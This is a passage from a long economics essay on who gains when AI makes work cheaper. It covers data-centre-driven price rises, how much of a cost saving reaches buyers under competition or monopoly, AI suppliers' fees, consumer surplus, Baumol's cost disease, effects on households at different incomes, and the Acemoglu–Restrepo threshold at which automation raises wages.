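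Even 3% is probably too high. An average of $700,000 per worker must include houses, and a finished house employs hardly anyone either. Building fewer houses would hurt workers mainly as tenants and buyers. The estimate also assumes that every dollar spent on data centres is diverted from other American investment, with none coming from extra saving or from abroad. Krugman's case for some downward pressure on wages is still plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

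### Dearer chips, phones and electricity

The building boom also raises prices directly, because data centres use things that households and other firms buy. In *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, O'Trakoun (2026) reports that American producers charged 26% more for semiconductors and other electronic components in April 2026 than a year earlier, the largest rise since records began in 1984. In February the increase for computers and related equipment was 7.8%, also a record. Prices of switchgear, which controls the flow of electricity, were rising by more than 10% a year.

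Some of this has reached consumers. Goldman Sachs analysts forecast in May that average prices of computers and non-Apple smartphones would rise by about 10% during the year, mainly because of memory chips, Lichtenberg reported in the Fortune article *Goldman* (2026). Makers of laptops, phones and cars had so far passed on only some of the extra cost. Household electricity prices were up 4.6% on the year, and data centres accounted for much of the growth in demand.

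Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to a year's inflation on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, excluding food and energy. It expected AI to add the same amount again over the next twelve months. The effect on the better-known consumer price index was only 0.1 points. On the higher estimate, a household would be paying about 60 cents more per $100 after two years because of AI. That is small, but so are buyers' gains to date, which Stanford HAI put at less than $1 per $100 of household spending.

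Consumer prices for software and accessories rose 14.5% in the year to May 2026, the most since at least 1977, and O'Trakoun calculates that this alone added more than 0.15 percentage points to inflation. The official figures probably exaggerate the increase, because statisticians do not adjust these prices for quality. When a company adds AI features to a program and charges more for it, the whole increase counts as inflation, even if the program has become more useful. For customers who never wanted the new features, though, the increase is real. Microsoft raised the price of its personal office subscription by 30% in January 2025, and Intuit raised that of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45% that August.

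Goldman Sachs expects AI to push prices up first and down later, once it makes firms more productive. Prices of chips and electrical equipment could plausibly follow this pattern even without a jump in productivity, since high prices pay for new factories. Power companies are also responding. Lichtenberg notes that American electricity output grew by about 2.5% in both 2024 and 2025, after staying flat for more than a decade. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* finds that even a fixed stock of compute need not earn its owners extra income for ever, unless demand keeps reaching its capacity. The supply of well-placed land and grid connections grows more slowly, so their owners are likely to benefit for longer than memory-chip makers.

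## Whether cost savings reach the buyer

The optimistic argument depends on competition turning lower costs into lower prices. A seller with few rivals can keep part of the savings even if it owns nothing scarce, such as chips or well-placed land.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. When pass-through is below 100%, the markup grows.

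### Competition and monopoly in numbers

Suppose a standard translation costs $100 to produce, and AI cuts this to $20. If many agencies compete and all can use AI on the same terms, the price also falls from $100 to $20, so pass-through is 100%. An agency that charged $30 would lose its customers to one charging $25, and agencies would keep undercutting each other until the price reached $20.

Now suppose there is only one agency. Nobody will pay more than $180, and each dollar below that brings in ten more customers, so the demand curve is a straight line.

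| Cost | Price | Customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $140 | 400 | $16,000 |
| $20, none of the saving passed on | $140 | 400 | $48,000 |
| $20, half passed on | $100 | 800 | $64,000 |
| $20, all passed on | $60 | 1,200 | $48,000 |

The monopoly lowers its price to gain customers, but by only half of the cost saving. Its profit, the markup multiplied by the number of customers, is largest when the price is midway between the cost and $180. So when the cost falls by $80, the most profitable price falls by $40.

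Other demand curves give other answers. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence: How Should Socially-minded Firms Price and Deploy AI?*, start from Lerner's rule for the most profitable price:

> (price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is 2 at every price, a monopoly always charges double its cost. When its cost falls 80%, from $100 to $20, its price also falls 80%, from $200 to $40. Buyers therefore save a lot, even though they still pay twice the cost.

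Buyers do worst when AI turns a competitive market into a monopoly. If only one agency has the AI, its most profitable price in the straight-line example is $100, the same as competing agencies charged when people did the work. It can take nearly all the customers by charging a cent less, so buyers save almost nothing. In the economy of 100 workers, average pay would fall from $100 to $94 with no lower prices to make up for it.

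Most markets are somewhere in between. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated a market in which two firms set prices with learning algorithms. After a sudden fall in costs, one firm passed on about 56% of the saving and the other about 44%. The simulation included only one size of cost cut, so these figures are an illustration rather than an estimate for real markets.

### Why top law firms can charge more

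Cheap AI can raise prices at the expensive end of a market. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, explain how this could happen with legal fees. A leading law firm has some clients with routine contracts, who would leave over a small difference in price, and others with so much at stake that they would not. Once AI helps cheaper firms handle routine contracts well, the clients with routine contracts leave. The leading firm has less work, but its remaining clients care less about price, so it can profitably charge them more.

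The biggest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025 while their billable hours barely grew, and demand grew faster at lower-priced firms. This fits the explanation, though work was already moving to cheaper firms before generative AI. A firm's average rate also rises when it loses its cheapest work, even if it doesn't raise its prices. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

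Some people have saved money by doing without a lawyer. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, was between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Zhang, Esposito and Yang compare these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts and estimate a rise of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. Some of the people representing themselves would otherwise have hired a lawyer and others would have dropped the case, but neither group needed law firms to cut their prices in order to gain.

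### The firm that uses AI and the firm that sells it

The firm that uses AI, or the firm that supplies it, can keep the saving instead of passing it on to the buyer. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a translation from $100 to $20, of which $5 pays a person to check it and $15 covers running the AI. If the supplier charges the translation agency $85 for the AI, the agency's cost is $90. Even fierce competition among agencies can then lower the price only to $90, and the supplier keeps $70 of the $80 saving. If the supplier has to pay that $70 to a chip maker for chips, the chip maker keeps it instead.

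If both the supplier and the agency are monopolies facing straight-line demand, each passes on half of any saving, so buyers get a quarter of a fall in the supplier's costs. In the model from *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), cheaper compute always raises both the supplier's profit and consumers' gains, although the firms in between can lose.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) work out how a monopoly supplier of AI would set its prices. In their main model, the supplier is foreign and can charge firms a usage fee on each unit they produce with AI, an access fee to use AI at all, or both. When firms in one industry adopt AI, they stop employing unskilled workers, who move into the rest of the economy and push down pay there.

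A usage fee raises the cost of each unit and therefore its price. An access fee keeps some firms out of the industry, so buyers have fewer products to choose from. Both also send money abroad. Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one formula:

> welfare with AI ÷ welfare before = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + access fee))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (income with AI ÷ income before)

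Here, welfare means the country's real income, α is the share of spending that goes to the industry, F is what each firm already pays for a licence to operate, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between firms' products.

For example, suppose α is 0.3, σ is 4, the access fee is a quarter of F, and national income falls by 10% because wages drop and fees go abroad. If AI halves unit costs, welfare still rises by about 8%. But if a high usage fee means unit costs fall by only 10%, welfare falls by about 9%, even with the same drop in income.

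The AI supplier can raise its fees only until a firm would do better to go back to employing people. In the model, it usually charges up to that limit. The limit falls as AI spreads, because displaced workers accept lower pay. If a government caps only one of the fees, the supplier raises the other.

Athey and Scott Morton warn of "double harm" to displaced workers, who lose pay when AI arrives and then pay more as consumers when the AI supplier raises its fees. In their model, firms either adopt AI and stop using unskilled labour or don't adopt it at all, so a slightly higher fee doesn't bring the jobs back. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, by contrast, AI and people do the same work for the same pay, so a supplier that holds back AI to keep its price high also protects those workers' wages, at consumers' expense.

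Even so, Lehr and Restrepo think AI companies that care about welfare should charge closer to cost. For each of 525 occupations, they imagined an AI that does the work at half the cost of a person. In every occupation, the gain in efficiency far outweighed concerns about who would lose. They make a possible exception for the first years, when workers have had little time to adjust. The two models differ on whether expensive AI protects the people it competes with, but in both, buyers pay for the supplier's market power.

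The assumption of a single foreign supplier fits a small country that imports its AI better than it fits the United States. It also doesn't describe today's market very well, since a supplier without rivals would have had little reason to let the price of a fixed quality of AI fall as fast as it has. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that open models, which anyone can download and run, and companies that quickly copy the leaders may limit suppliers' power.

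### New firms

AI also makes it cheaper to start a business, so a firm that keeps its savings instead of lowering its prices risks losing customers to new competitors. A translator can leave an agency, buy an AI subscription and charge less than the agency does.

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares American industries whose tasks people often do with AI to other industries, before and after generative AI became publicly available in 2022. Startup formation rose 20% more in the first group. The new firms were about 25% smaller than they would otherwise have been, and more of them were outside the usual centres of venture capital.

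A new firm may not be a serious competitor. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) looked at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that new workplaces created no more jobs in industries exposed to AI than elsewhere in the same sector. Small firms might compete on price without hiring anyone, but they would probably need time to win many customers. New translation agencies also don't lower the AI supplier's fee if they all have to buy the same AI. AI may also help some existing firms more than new ones. In Firooz, Leduc and Liu's (2026) model, wider use of AI raises productivity but also the average markup.

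### Prices in industries that use AI

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the country's GDP figures, has published some of the most direct evidence on prices. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, studied 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023. They counted an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for AI use in a Census survey, and they treated 2022 and 2023 as the years with AI. These are the average yearly price increases:

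| | 1997–2021 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% |

The gap in price growth between AI-intensive industries and other industries widened from 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points. Highfill and Samuels therefore estimate that prices in AI-intensive industries grew about 2 points a year more slowly than they would have without the difference in AI use. Price growth still sped up in those industries during the inflation that followed the pandemic, but by less than it did elsewhere.

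Labour's share of the value of output also fell in AI-intensive industries, by 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the others, while capital's share rose by 0.8 points. Some of the saving on labour may therefore have gone to owners. Labour costs added about 1.1 points a year less to prices in these industries, while capital costs added about 1 point more, though the capital figure is statistically uncertain. These effects nearly cancel, so most of the price gap comes from the remainder, which the accounts treat as productivity. By the study's averages, about two-fifths of that productivity gap arose because productivity fell in the other industries. Lingering pandemic disruption could explain this as well as AI could.

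The sample is also small, with only 22 yearly observations of AI-intensive industries after 2021. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. Highfill and Samuels say they have not shown that AI caused the slower price growth.

Jose Carreño, an economist at Oregon State University, found a similar pattern over a longer period by comparing occupations' exposure to AI with official data on new businesses and producer prices. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*, growth in startup activity in highly exposed sectors was about 9 percentage points higher in 2025 than expected from earlier trends. Before the pandemic, prices in exposed industries moved like other prices. They began to rise more slowly around 2021, and the gap widened in 2025. Generative AI cannot have started the gap, which opened more than a year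 before ChatGPT was released, but it is a more plausible cause of the later widening.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) links AI activity to higher inflation. Its quarterly index of AI activity combines investment, the stock of related capital, data-centre construction and patents. Between 2007 and 2025, prices rose faster in quarters when the index rose faster. On average, the index accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of yearly inflation. A separate comparison of industries found that after late 2022, producer prices rose 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries where work involved more analysis and information processing.

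The national result is not really about AI labour, because the index counts all investment in software, computing equipment and research, most of which had little to do with AI in 2007. The index also measures the building of AI more than its use, so it reflects demand for things such as electricity and the chips that data centres have made more expensive. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), whose simulation Abo-Zaid cites, show that households and firms that expect AI to make them richer may spend more before it improves productivity, which pushes up prices. AI could therefore raise prices across the economy for a time while making some services cheaper relative to others. Highfill and Samuels could not detect a general rise, because they only compared industries with one another.

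That does not resolve the disagreement between Abo-Zaid's comparison of industries and Carreño's. Both studied producer prices and measured what AI could affect rather than how much firms used it. Timing may partly explain the disagreement. After the pandemic, goods prices jumped first and many service prices followed, so prices in an office-based industry could appear to rise slowly or quickly depending on the starting date.

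Measuring actual use seems more informative. Highfill and Samuels did so for the United States, and Borowski, Fidrmuc and Jaworski for the European Union, using official data on AI use in 2024 that Swedroe describes. Both groups found slower price growth where firms used more AI. This modestly supports the optimist's premise, but none of these studies measured a cost saving and followed it to the buyer, so none gives a figure for pass-through.

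### More code, few more products

Buyers also gain less if AI makes only one stage of production cheap. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

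Developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program). They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more finished versions. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage, which means extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer.

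Suppose a stage of production initially depends equally on code and human review. A value of 0.25 then implies that doubling the code raises output by about 21%. Unlimited free code raises it by only 26%, unless people also review more or AI takes over reviewing too.

Users have gained even less than the number of releases suggests. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four large marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where cheaper code could lower costs without producing an app.

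### Value that price indices miss

Some gains to buyers don't appear in official prices. Suppose someone who used to pay a translator $30 to translate a letter now gets an equally good translation from a free chatbot. That person saves $30, but if translators still charge $30, a price index that tracks their fees doesn't change. GDP falls by $30 until the person spends the money on something else. A neighbour who valued a translation at $10 and never bought one now gets it free, and official statistics don't record that $10 gain either.

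Consumer surplus is the value people get beyond what they pay. The free chatbot adds $40 of it, $30 for the first person and $10 for the neighbour.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the consumer surplus from AI tools by asking American users whether they would give them up for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the answers of 1,908 people in March 2026, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives the $172 billion a year that Stanford HAI reports. By July the estimate had risen to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, because there were more users, though the average value per user had fallen slightly.

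Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025, so users appear to keep most of the value. But a few users account for much of it. Half would give up the tools for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total for March would be only $16 billion. The true total could be higher than $172 billion, since 12% of people refused even $500 and the calculation counted no value above that. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, so the answers may not match what people would do with real money.

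The survey also measures more than savings on AI labour. The most common use, reported by 83% of users, was looking up information, which most people never paid anyone to do for them.

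## How much a household saves when only some things become cheap

Even if competition passes every cost saving on to buyers, a household can save no more than it already spends on the things AI makes cheaper. The nurse in the earlier example spent 15% of the budget on such services, so even if those services became free, the nurse would save only $15 of every $100 when buying the same things as before.

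### Baumol's cost disease

Suppose an hour of work produces either one shirt or one haircut, and everyone earns $20 an hour. Ignoring cloth and other costs, each sells for $20. Machines then let a worker make ten shirts an hour, so a shirt costs $2 while a haircut still costs $20. For a household that buys one of each, the haircut's share of the total rises from 50% to 91%.

Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. The name is misleading because the household is better off. It can now earn enough to buy both in 1.1 hours of work instead of two. But a haircut now costs as much as ten shirts instead of one. In practice, wages tend to rise as machines make workers more productive, and barbers' pay has to keep up or they would leave for other jobs. Haircuts therefore become more expensive in dollars too. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* argues that the model still explains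 why prices in health, education and the arts tend to rise faster than the prices of goods.

As a service takes up less of the budget, further cuts in its price save the household less. If AI services start at 30% of spending, an 80% price cut lowers the cost of buying the same things by 24%. A second 80% cut lowers the remaining cost by 6%, and a third by 1%.

When only some things become cheap, the economy's growth rate can look disappointing even if AI has changed a great deal. In *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Coey (2025) argues that living standards could rise greatly while cost disease holds down overall growth, so it is more useful to ask how much AI raises productivity in each industry.

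### Why workers might prefer AI to be far better than they are

Benjamin Jones makes an optimistic argument from the same pattern in an essay for AI Frontiers. In the eighteenth century, 80–90% of American workers farmed. Fewer than 2% do now, and by 2001 one combine harvester could process a million pounds of corn in eight hours. Real income per worker is now about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. A colonial farm labourer told in advance about the machines might have expected workers to become poor and the machines' owners to take most of the income.

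Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, which still need many people. If farmers gave their corn away, the chips would still cost about $3.90. The remaining steps are bottlenecks. The economy needs more of them to keep growing, and they become very expensive if their supply does not grow.

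Computing is a more extreme case. A person takes about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. Benjamin Jones calculates that his phone can do 500 billion such multiplications in that minute, at one five-thousandth of the cost of the person's time, which makes each one 2.5 quadrillion times cheaper. Yet business investment in computers and software is only about 4% of GDP, and Americans spend several times more on restaurant meals than on computers.

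He concludes that if AI is going to take a job, workers should hope it does the job far better than they can. Suppose people earn $15 of every $100 of national income from some service. An AI that does the same work for $14 saves buyers only $1, and its owners receive $14 that used to go to workers. An AI that does it for 15 cents saves buyers $14.85, which they can spend on things that people still make. If this happens to many services, very little of total spending goes to AI, and most income goes to people who work at the bottlenecks.

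Benjamin Jones accepts that rapid change could badly hurt people who have no other work to go to. He also accepts that if machines could do everything, their owners would receive almost all income, though he thinks this is still far off.

However, if the bottleneck is scarce land rather than human work, much of the money goes to landowners. The argument also holds only if people spend less in total on a service as it becomes cheaper. If they bought so much more of it that their total spending on it rose, the owners of the AI would take a growing share.

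### When part of the budget becomes free

Suppose services that make up 30% of a household's spending become free, while its pay and all other prices stay the same. A standard price index gives the cost of keeping the household as well off as before:

> P = [s × p^(1 − σ) + (1 − s)]^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

P is the new cost as a fraction of the old one, s is the budget share of the services, p is their new price as a fraction of the old price, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between these services and everything else. Real income is multiplied by 1 ÷ P.

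If the services are free, p is 0. As long as σ is below 1, the first term disappears:

> 1 ÷ P = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With s at 0.3, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43.

If σ is 0, the power is 1, so real income rises by a factor of 1.43. The household always wants things in the same proportions, as with left and right shoes. It can now spend all $100 on everything else, up from $70, so it consumes 1.43 times as much of both those things and the free services.

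If σ is 0.5, the power is 2, and real income roughly doubles (1.43 × 1.43 = 2.04). The household still buys 1.43 times as much of everything else, but it also replaces some things it used to pay for with free services, such as using free repair advice instead of calling a plumber. This substitution multiplies real income by another 1.43.

If σ is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, and the index becomes P = p^s instead. Every tenfold fall in price then doubles real income (10^0.3 is about 2), so there is no ceiling. This is hard to believe for very large price cuts, because the household would keep becoming better off from more tax advice and translation alone, without any more food or a larger home.

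The elasticity matters much less when the services are cheap but not free:

| Fall in price | Real income, σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | × 1.32 | × 1.44 | × 1.62 |
| 90% | × 1.37 | × 1.58 | × 2.00 |
| 99% | × 1.42 | × 1.88 | × 3.98 |
| 100% | × 1.43 | × 2.04 | no ceiling |

The share of the budget that becomes cheap matters more. If services worth 90% of spending became free and pay somehow held up, real income would rise tenfold with no substitution and a hundredfold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from making the last few expensive things cheap.

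### What the elasticity might be

If something becomes cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their money on it, that suggests an elasticity below 1. Food fits this pattern. 80–90% of Americans once farmed, but the average household now spends 13% of its budget on food. Health and education fit too, since they have become relatively expensive and services have grown as a share of the economy. But as people get richer, they also tend to spend a smaller share of their money on food and a larger share on health care, so some of this would have happened even if relative prices had never changed.

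Computers are a partial exception. They had few uses in the 1960s, and businesses now spend a much larger share of GDP on them even though computing has become far cheaper. People kept finding new uses for them, which suggests an elasticity above 1 for at least part of that time. Spending on AI services could also rise for a while as their price falls.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a similar idea to production in *Past Automation and Future AI*. In their model of the American economy, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks that machines cannot do, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so moving a task from people to machines raises growth. Even so, growth speeds up only slowly in their model.

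Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that Jones makes this argument while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

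Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, writes that Charles Jones and Tonetti's results suggest output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might not be detectable until after 2100. Many AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years. Coey thinks the disagreement is mostly about how much bottlenecks limit growth. Charles Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to past automation, so it could greatly underestimate the pace of growth if AI takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

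None of these estimates measures how households respond when a service becomes almost free. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 is between code and human review, which programmers combine to make software. The evidence mostly supports an elasticity below 1 between broad kinds of spending, which would limit the gain however far the price falls, but it doesn't establish the size of that limit. An 80% price cut gives a gain of between 32% and 62% for any elasticity between 0 and 1.

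Official figures would probably show the lower end of that range. Jaravel (2024), in *Distributional Consumer Price Indices*, explains that the main American price index is equivalent to assuming an elasticity of zero. Statisticians also publish a "chained" index that allows for substitution, but it takes longer to produce.

A 30% budget share is high for services that households buy directly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the average American household spent 7.9% of its budget on health care in 2025, 1.9% on education and 1.6% on miscellaneous items. Legal fees are only part of the miscellaneous category, as Meyers, Paulin and Thiel show. If all three categories became free, a household that could not substitute would be about 13% better off. But much of that spending pays for hands-on care and other things AI cannot provide alone.

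To reach 30%, AI would also have to replace much of the office work behind other purchases, such as insurance and banking. As with corn chips, only part of those prices can fall. If paperwork makes up a fifth of an insurance policy's cost and becomes free, the policy becomes at most 20% cheaper.

### Whose basket becomes cheaper

Poorer households spend more of their money on necessities. The housing and food shares below are 2021 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quintiles of income before taxes*. The health care and education shares are approximate 2024 figures, based on changes that Meyers, Paulin and Thiel report and totals from the Bureau's *Consumer Expenditures* (2025).

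| Share of household spending | Lowest-income fifth | Highest-income fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, including utilities | 41.6% | 30.0% |
| Food | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Health care | about 10% | about 6.5% |
| Education | about 2.4% | about 3% |

Cheaper health care would therefore help poorer households more, relative to what they spend, while cheaper education would help the richest fifth slightly more than the poorest. Education takes only about 1% of spending in the second and third fifths. But housing and food together take 57% of the poorest fifth's spending and 41% of the richest fifth's. Even if everything else became free, households that had to keep buying things in the same proportions could buy only 1.7 times as much as before in the poorest fifth, compared with 2.4 times in the richest.

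The same percentage saving on spending is a larger share of income for poorer households. In 2025 the richest fifth spent 56% of their income before tax, while the poorest fifth spent about twice their reported income. A 10% saving on spending was worth 5.6% of income to the richest fifth and 21% to the poorest. Many of the poorest households live on pensions, benefits or savings, and in 2021 they had an average of only 0.4 earners. They have little pay for AI to reduce, but they could still lose if their benefits are tied to the official price index. For example, if AI lowers the index by 5% but the price of what a pensioner buys by only 2%, a pension that follows the index buys about 3% less.

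Jaravel measured inflation for each income group by weighting the price changes behind the official index by what that group buys. Between 2002 and 2019, the income gap between the top and bottom fifths grew by 22.6% using these separate indices, compared with 15.6% using one index for everyone, because prices rose faster for the things poorer households buy. Rent, vehicles, air fares, cigarettes and electricity accounted for over 60% of the inflation gap. AI could widen that gap further if office-based services become cheaper while data centres push up electricity bills.

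Poorer households do not always face the highest inflation. Jaravel found that between May 2020 and May 2022, prices rose by 13% for people at the bottom of the income distribution, 14.5% for the middle class and 14% for those at the top. The difference arose because petrol and vehicles take up a larger share of middle-class budgets.

Jaravel's index misses differences within each category, such as between cheap and expensive bread, and these can be large. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (2025) found that, during Britain's recent surge, inflation was 7.4 percentage points higher for the tenth of households that spent least than for the tenth that spent most. Differences within narrow product categories accounted for over half of inflation inequality.

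Companies develop more new products where there is more money to earn. Equitable Growth's *Inflation inequality in the United States is due to imbalanced product innovation* describes earlier work in which Jaravel used shop-scanner data to show that growing markets attract more products and more competition, which slows price rises. Companies developed more of these new products for richer customers. They could do the same with AI services, although software costs so little to copy that a free version can reach nearly everyone.

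### Rents

AI might make it cheaper to design a home or handle the paperwork, but buyers and tenants still pay for land and building work. Higher incomes can also push rents up when households compete for the same few districts.

Poorer households would bear more of that cost. In 2021, 55% of households in the lowest-income fifth rented their homes, compared with 14% in the highest. Rent made up 15.2% of average spending in the lowest fifth and 2.8% in the highest. A 20% rise in rents would therefore cost the average household in the lowest fifth 3% of its spending, compared with 0.6% in the highest.

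Those averages include homeowners, who pay no rent. If tenants in the lowest fifth spend about as much in total as homeowners in that fifth, rent takes around 28% of their budgets. A 20% rise in rent would then cost them between 5% and 6% of their budgets, nearly half of the 12% that the nurse saved on AI services.

Richer households also use a lot of housing, but they mostly own it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. As a share of spending, this estimated rent is 7.4 percentage points higher for the top fifth of households than for the bottom fifth. When rents rise, homeowners in effect pay the increase to themselves.

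### Law and medicine

Patients still need nurses, surgeons and carers when diagnosis becomes cheaper, as Benjamin Jones points out. That need may even grow if more people discover that they need treatment. Licensing can also keep prices up for work that AI does well.

Suppose a visit to a doctor costs $150, of which $100 pays for the doctor's time and $50 for the premises and other staff, and an AI can diagnose the patient for $5. If the law lets a nurse act on the AI's advice in place of the doctor for another $25, the visit costs $80. If a doctor still has to spend as long on each patient, it costs $155. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, sees an opportunity in something like the first arrangement, with AI extending expertise to more workers. Patients would gain more if this also increased competition.

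Staffing rules limit savings more directly. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* notes that many American states cap the number of children per teacher in child care and the first years of school, and proposes similar rules for other care workers. Such rules may protect children and patients as well as jobs. But parents would still pay for the same number of teachers even if AI did most of the planning and paperwork.

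People who cannot afford professional help today could also gain, although price indices would not capture this gain, just as they do not capture the neighbour's free translation. Suppose a tenant facing eviction could pay at most $300 for legal advice, but a lawyer charges $1,500. If an AI gives equally good advice for $20, the tenant gains $280 by the usual measure. A richer tenant who would have hired the lawyer saves $1,480.

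The richer tenant's gain is larger in dollars only because the measure depends on what people can afford to pay. For the poorer tenant, the advice may determine whether the family keeps its home. The recent rise in self-represented cases in American federal courts suggests that some people are already using AI in place of a lawyer. But someone without a lawyer may have nobody to catch the AI's mistakes, a risk that licensing is meant to reduce.

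## Workers whose own skill becomes cheap

Cheaper services save households part of their budget, but the people who sell those services can lose far more in pay. The economists Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu developed the best-known model of how this happens. In their model, production is a list of tasks that people or machines can do. A translation agency, for example, has to find clients, translate, check the result and send invoices.

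Acemoglu and Restrepo explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* that automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Demand for labour falls when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect), but it rises when automation lowers costs and so raises real incomes and output (the productivity effect). If AI takes over translating, a translation agency needs fewer translators. But cheaper translation attracts more customers and leaves them with more money, so the agency and other firms need more people for the tasks that AI can't do.

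### How cheap the machine has to be

In the simplest version of the model, all workers are alike and buyers spend the same amount on every task, however cheap it becomes. The stock of capital is fixed, so firms can automate a new task only by moving machines from other tasks.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. Labour's share of income is then 60%, and the wage follows the rule from the competitive models:

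> wage = labour share × output per worker

If machines take over one more task, the labour share falls from 60% to 59%. This displacement effect lowers the wage by one-sixtieth, or about 1.7%.

The productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. The task accounts for 1% of spending, so output rises by about 1% multiplied by the natural logarithm of the cost ratio, meaning the person's cost divided by the machine's. Wages rise if this gain is larger than the loss from displacement:

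> ln(person's cost ÷ machine's cost) > 1 ÷ labour share

With a labour share of 60%, the right-hand side is 1.67, so the person must cost at least 5.3 times as much as the machine.

| Machine's cost, as a share of the person's | Output, capital fixed | Average wage, capital fixed | Average wage, capital can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.1% | −1.6% | +0.2% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| 19% | +1.7% | 0% | +2.9% |
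| 5% | +3.0% | +1.3% | +5.2% |
| 1% | +4.7% | +2.9% | +8.1% |

The last column shows why this result is consistent with Caselli and Manning's proof that average wages rise. The proof assumes that capital can grow. When capital can't grow, the owners of the existing machines take part of the gain.

The threshold gets stricter as machines take over more work, because each lost task is a larger part of the work people have left. At a labour share of 40%, the machine must cost less than about 8% of what the person costs.

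The machine must also be cheaper for the average wage to rise if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Equal spending on every task means an elasticity of exactly 1, but the evidence on broad kinds of spending mostly suggests a lower figure. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a labour share of 60%, the machine must cost less than 3% of what the person costs. At 0.4 or below, the average wage falls even if the machine is free, because displaced people crowd into the remaining human tasks while the stock of capital, which is assumed fixed, limits how much more the economy can produce.

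### Self-checkouts and near-free AI

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that the main threat to wages comes from "so-so technologies", which replace people but save little. "Brilliant" technologies are less of a threat because they save enough to create demand for other work. In a World Economic Forum (2020) article, Acemoglu gives supermarket self-checkouts and automated phone menus as examples of so-so technologies. A self-checkout saves the shop a cashier's wages, but the customer still has to scan the shopping.

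AI that costs nearly as much as a person is so-so in this sense, but it may not stay that way for long. If the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, AI that starts out costing as much as a person will cost 19% as much after about eight months. The same fall takes sixteen months at the rate Zhang and colleagues found, and more than three years at Zhu's rate. The AI in the example of the nurse and the translator costs 20% as much as the people it replaces, so it is almost exactly at the threshold.

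However, the relevant cost here is the price the firm using the AI pays. If a supplier charged a translation agency $85 for AI that costs $15 to run, for example, the average wage would fall instead of rising slightly.

### Sudden and gradual falls in pay

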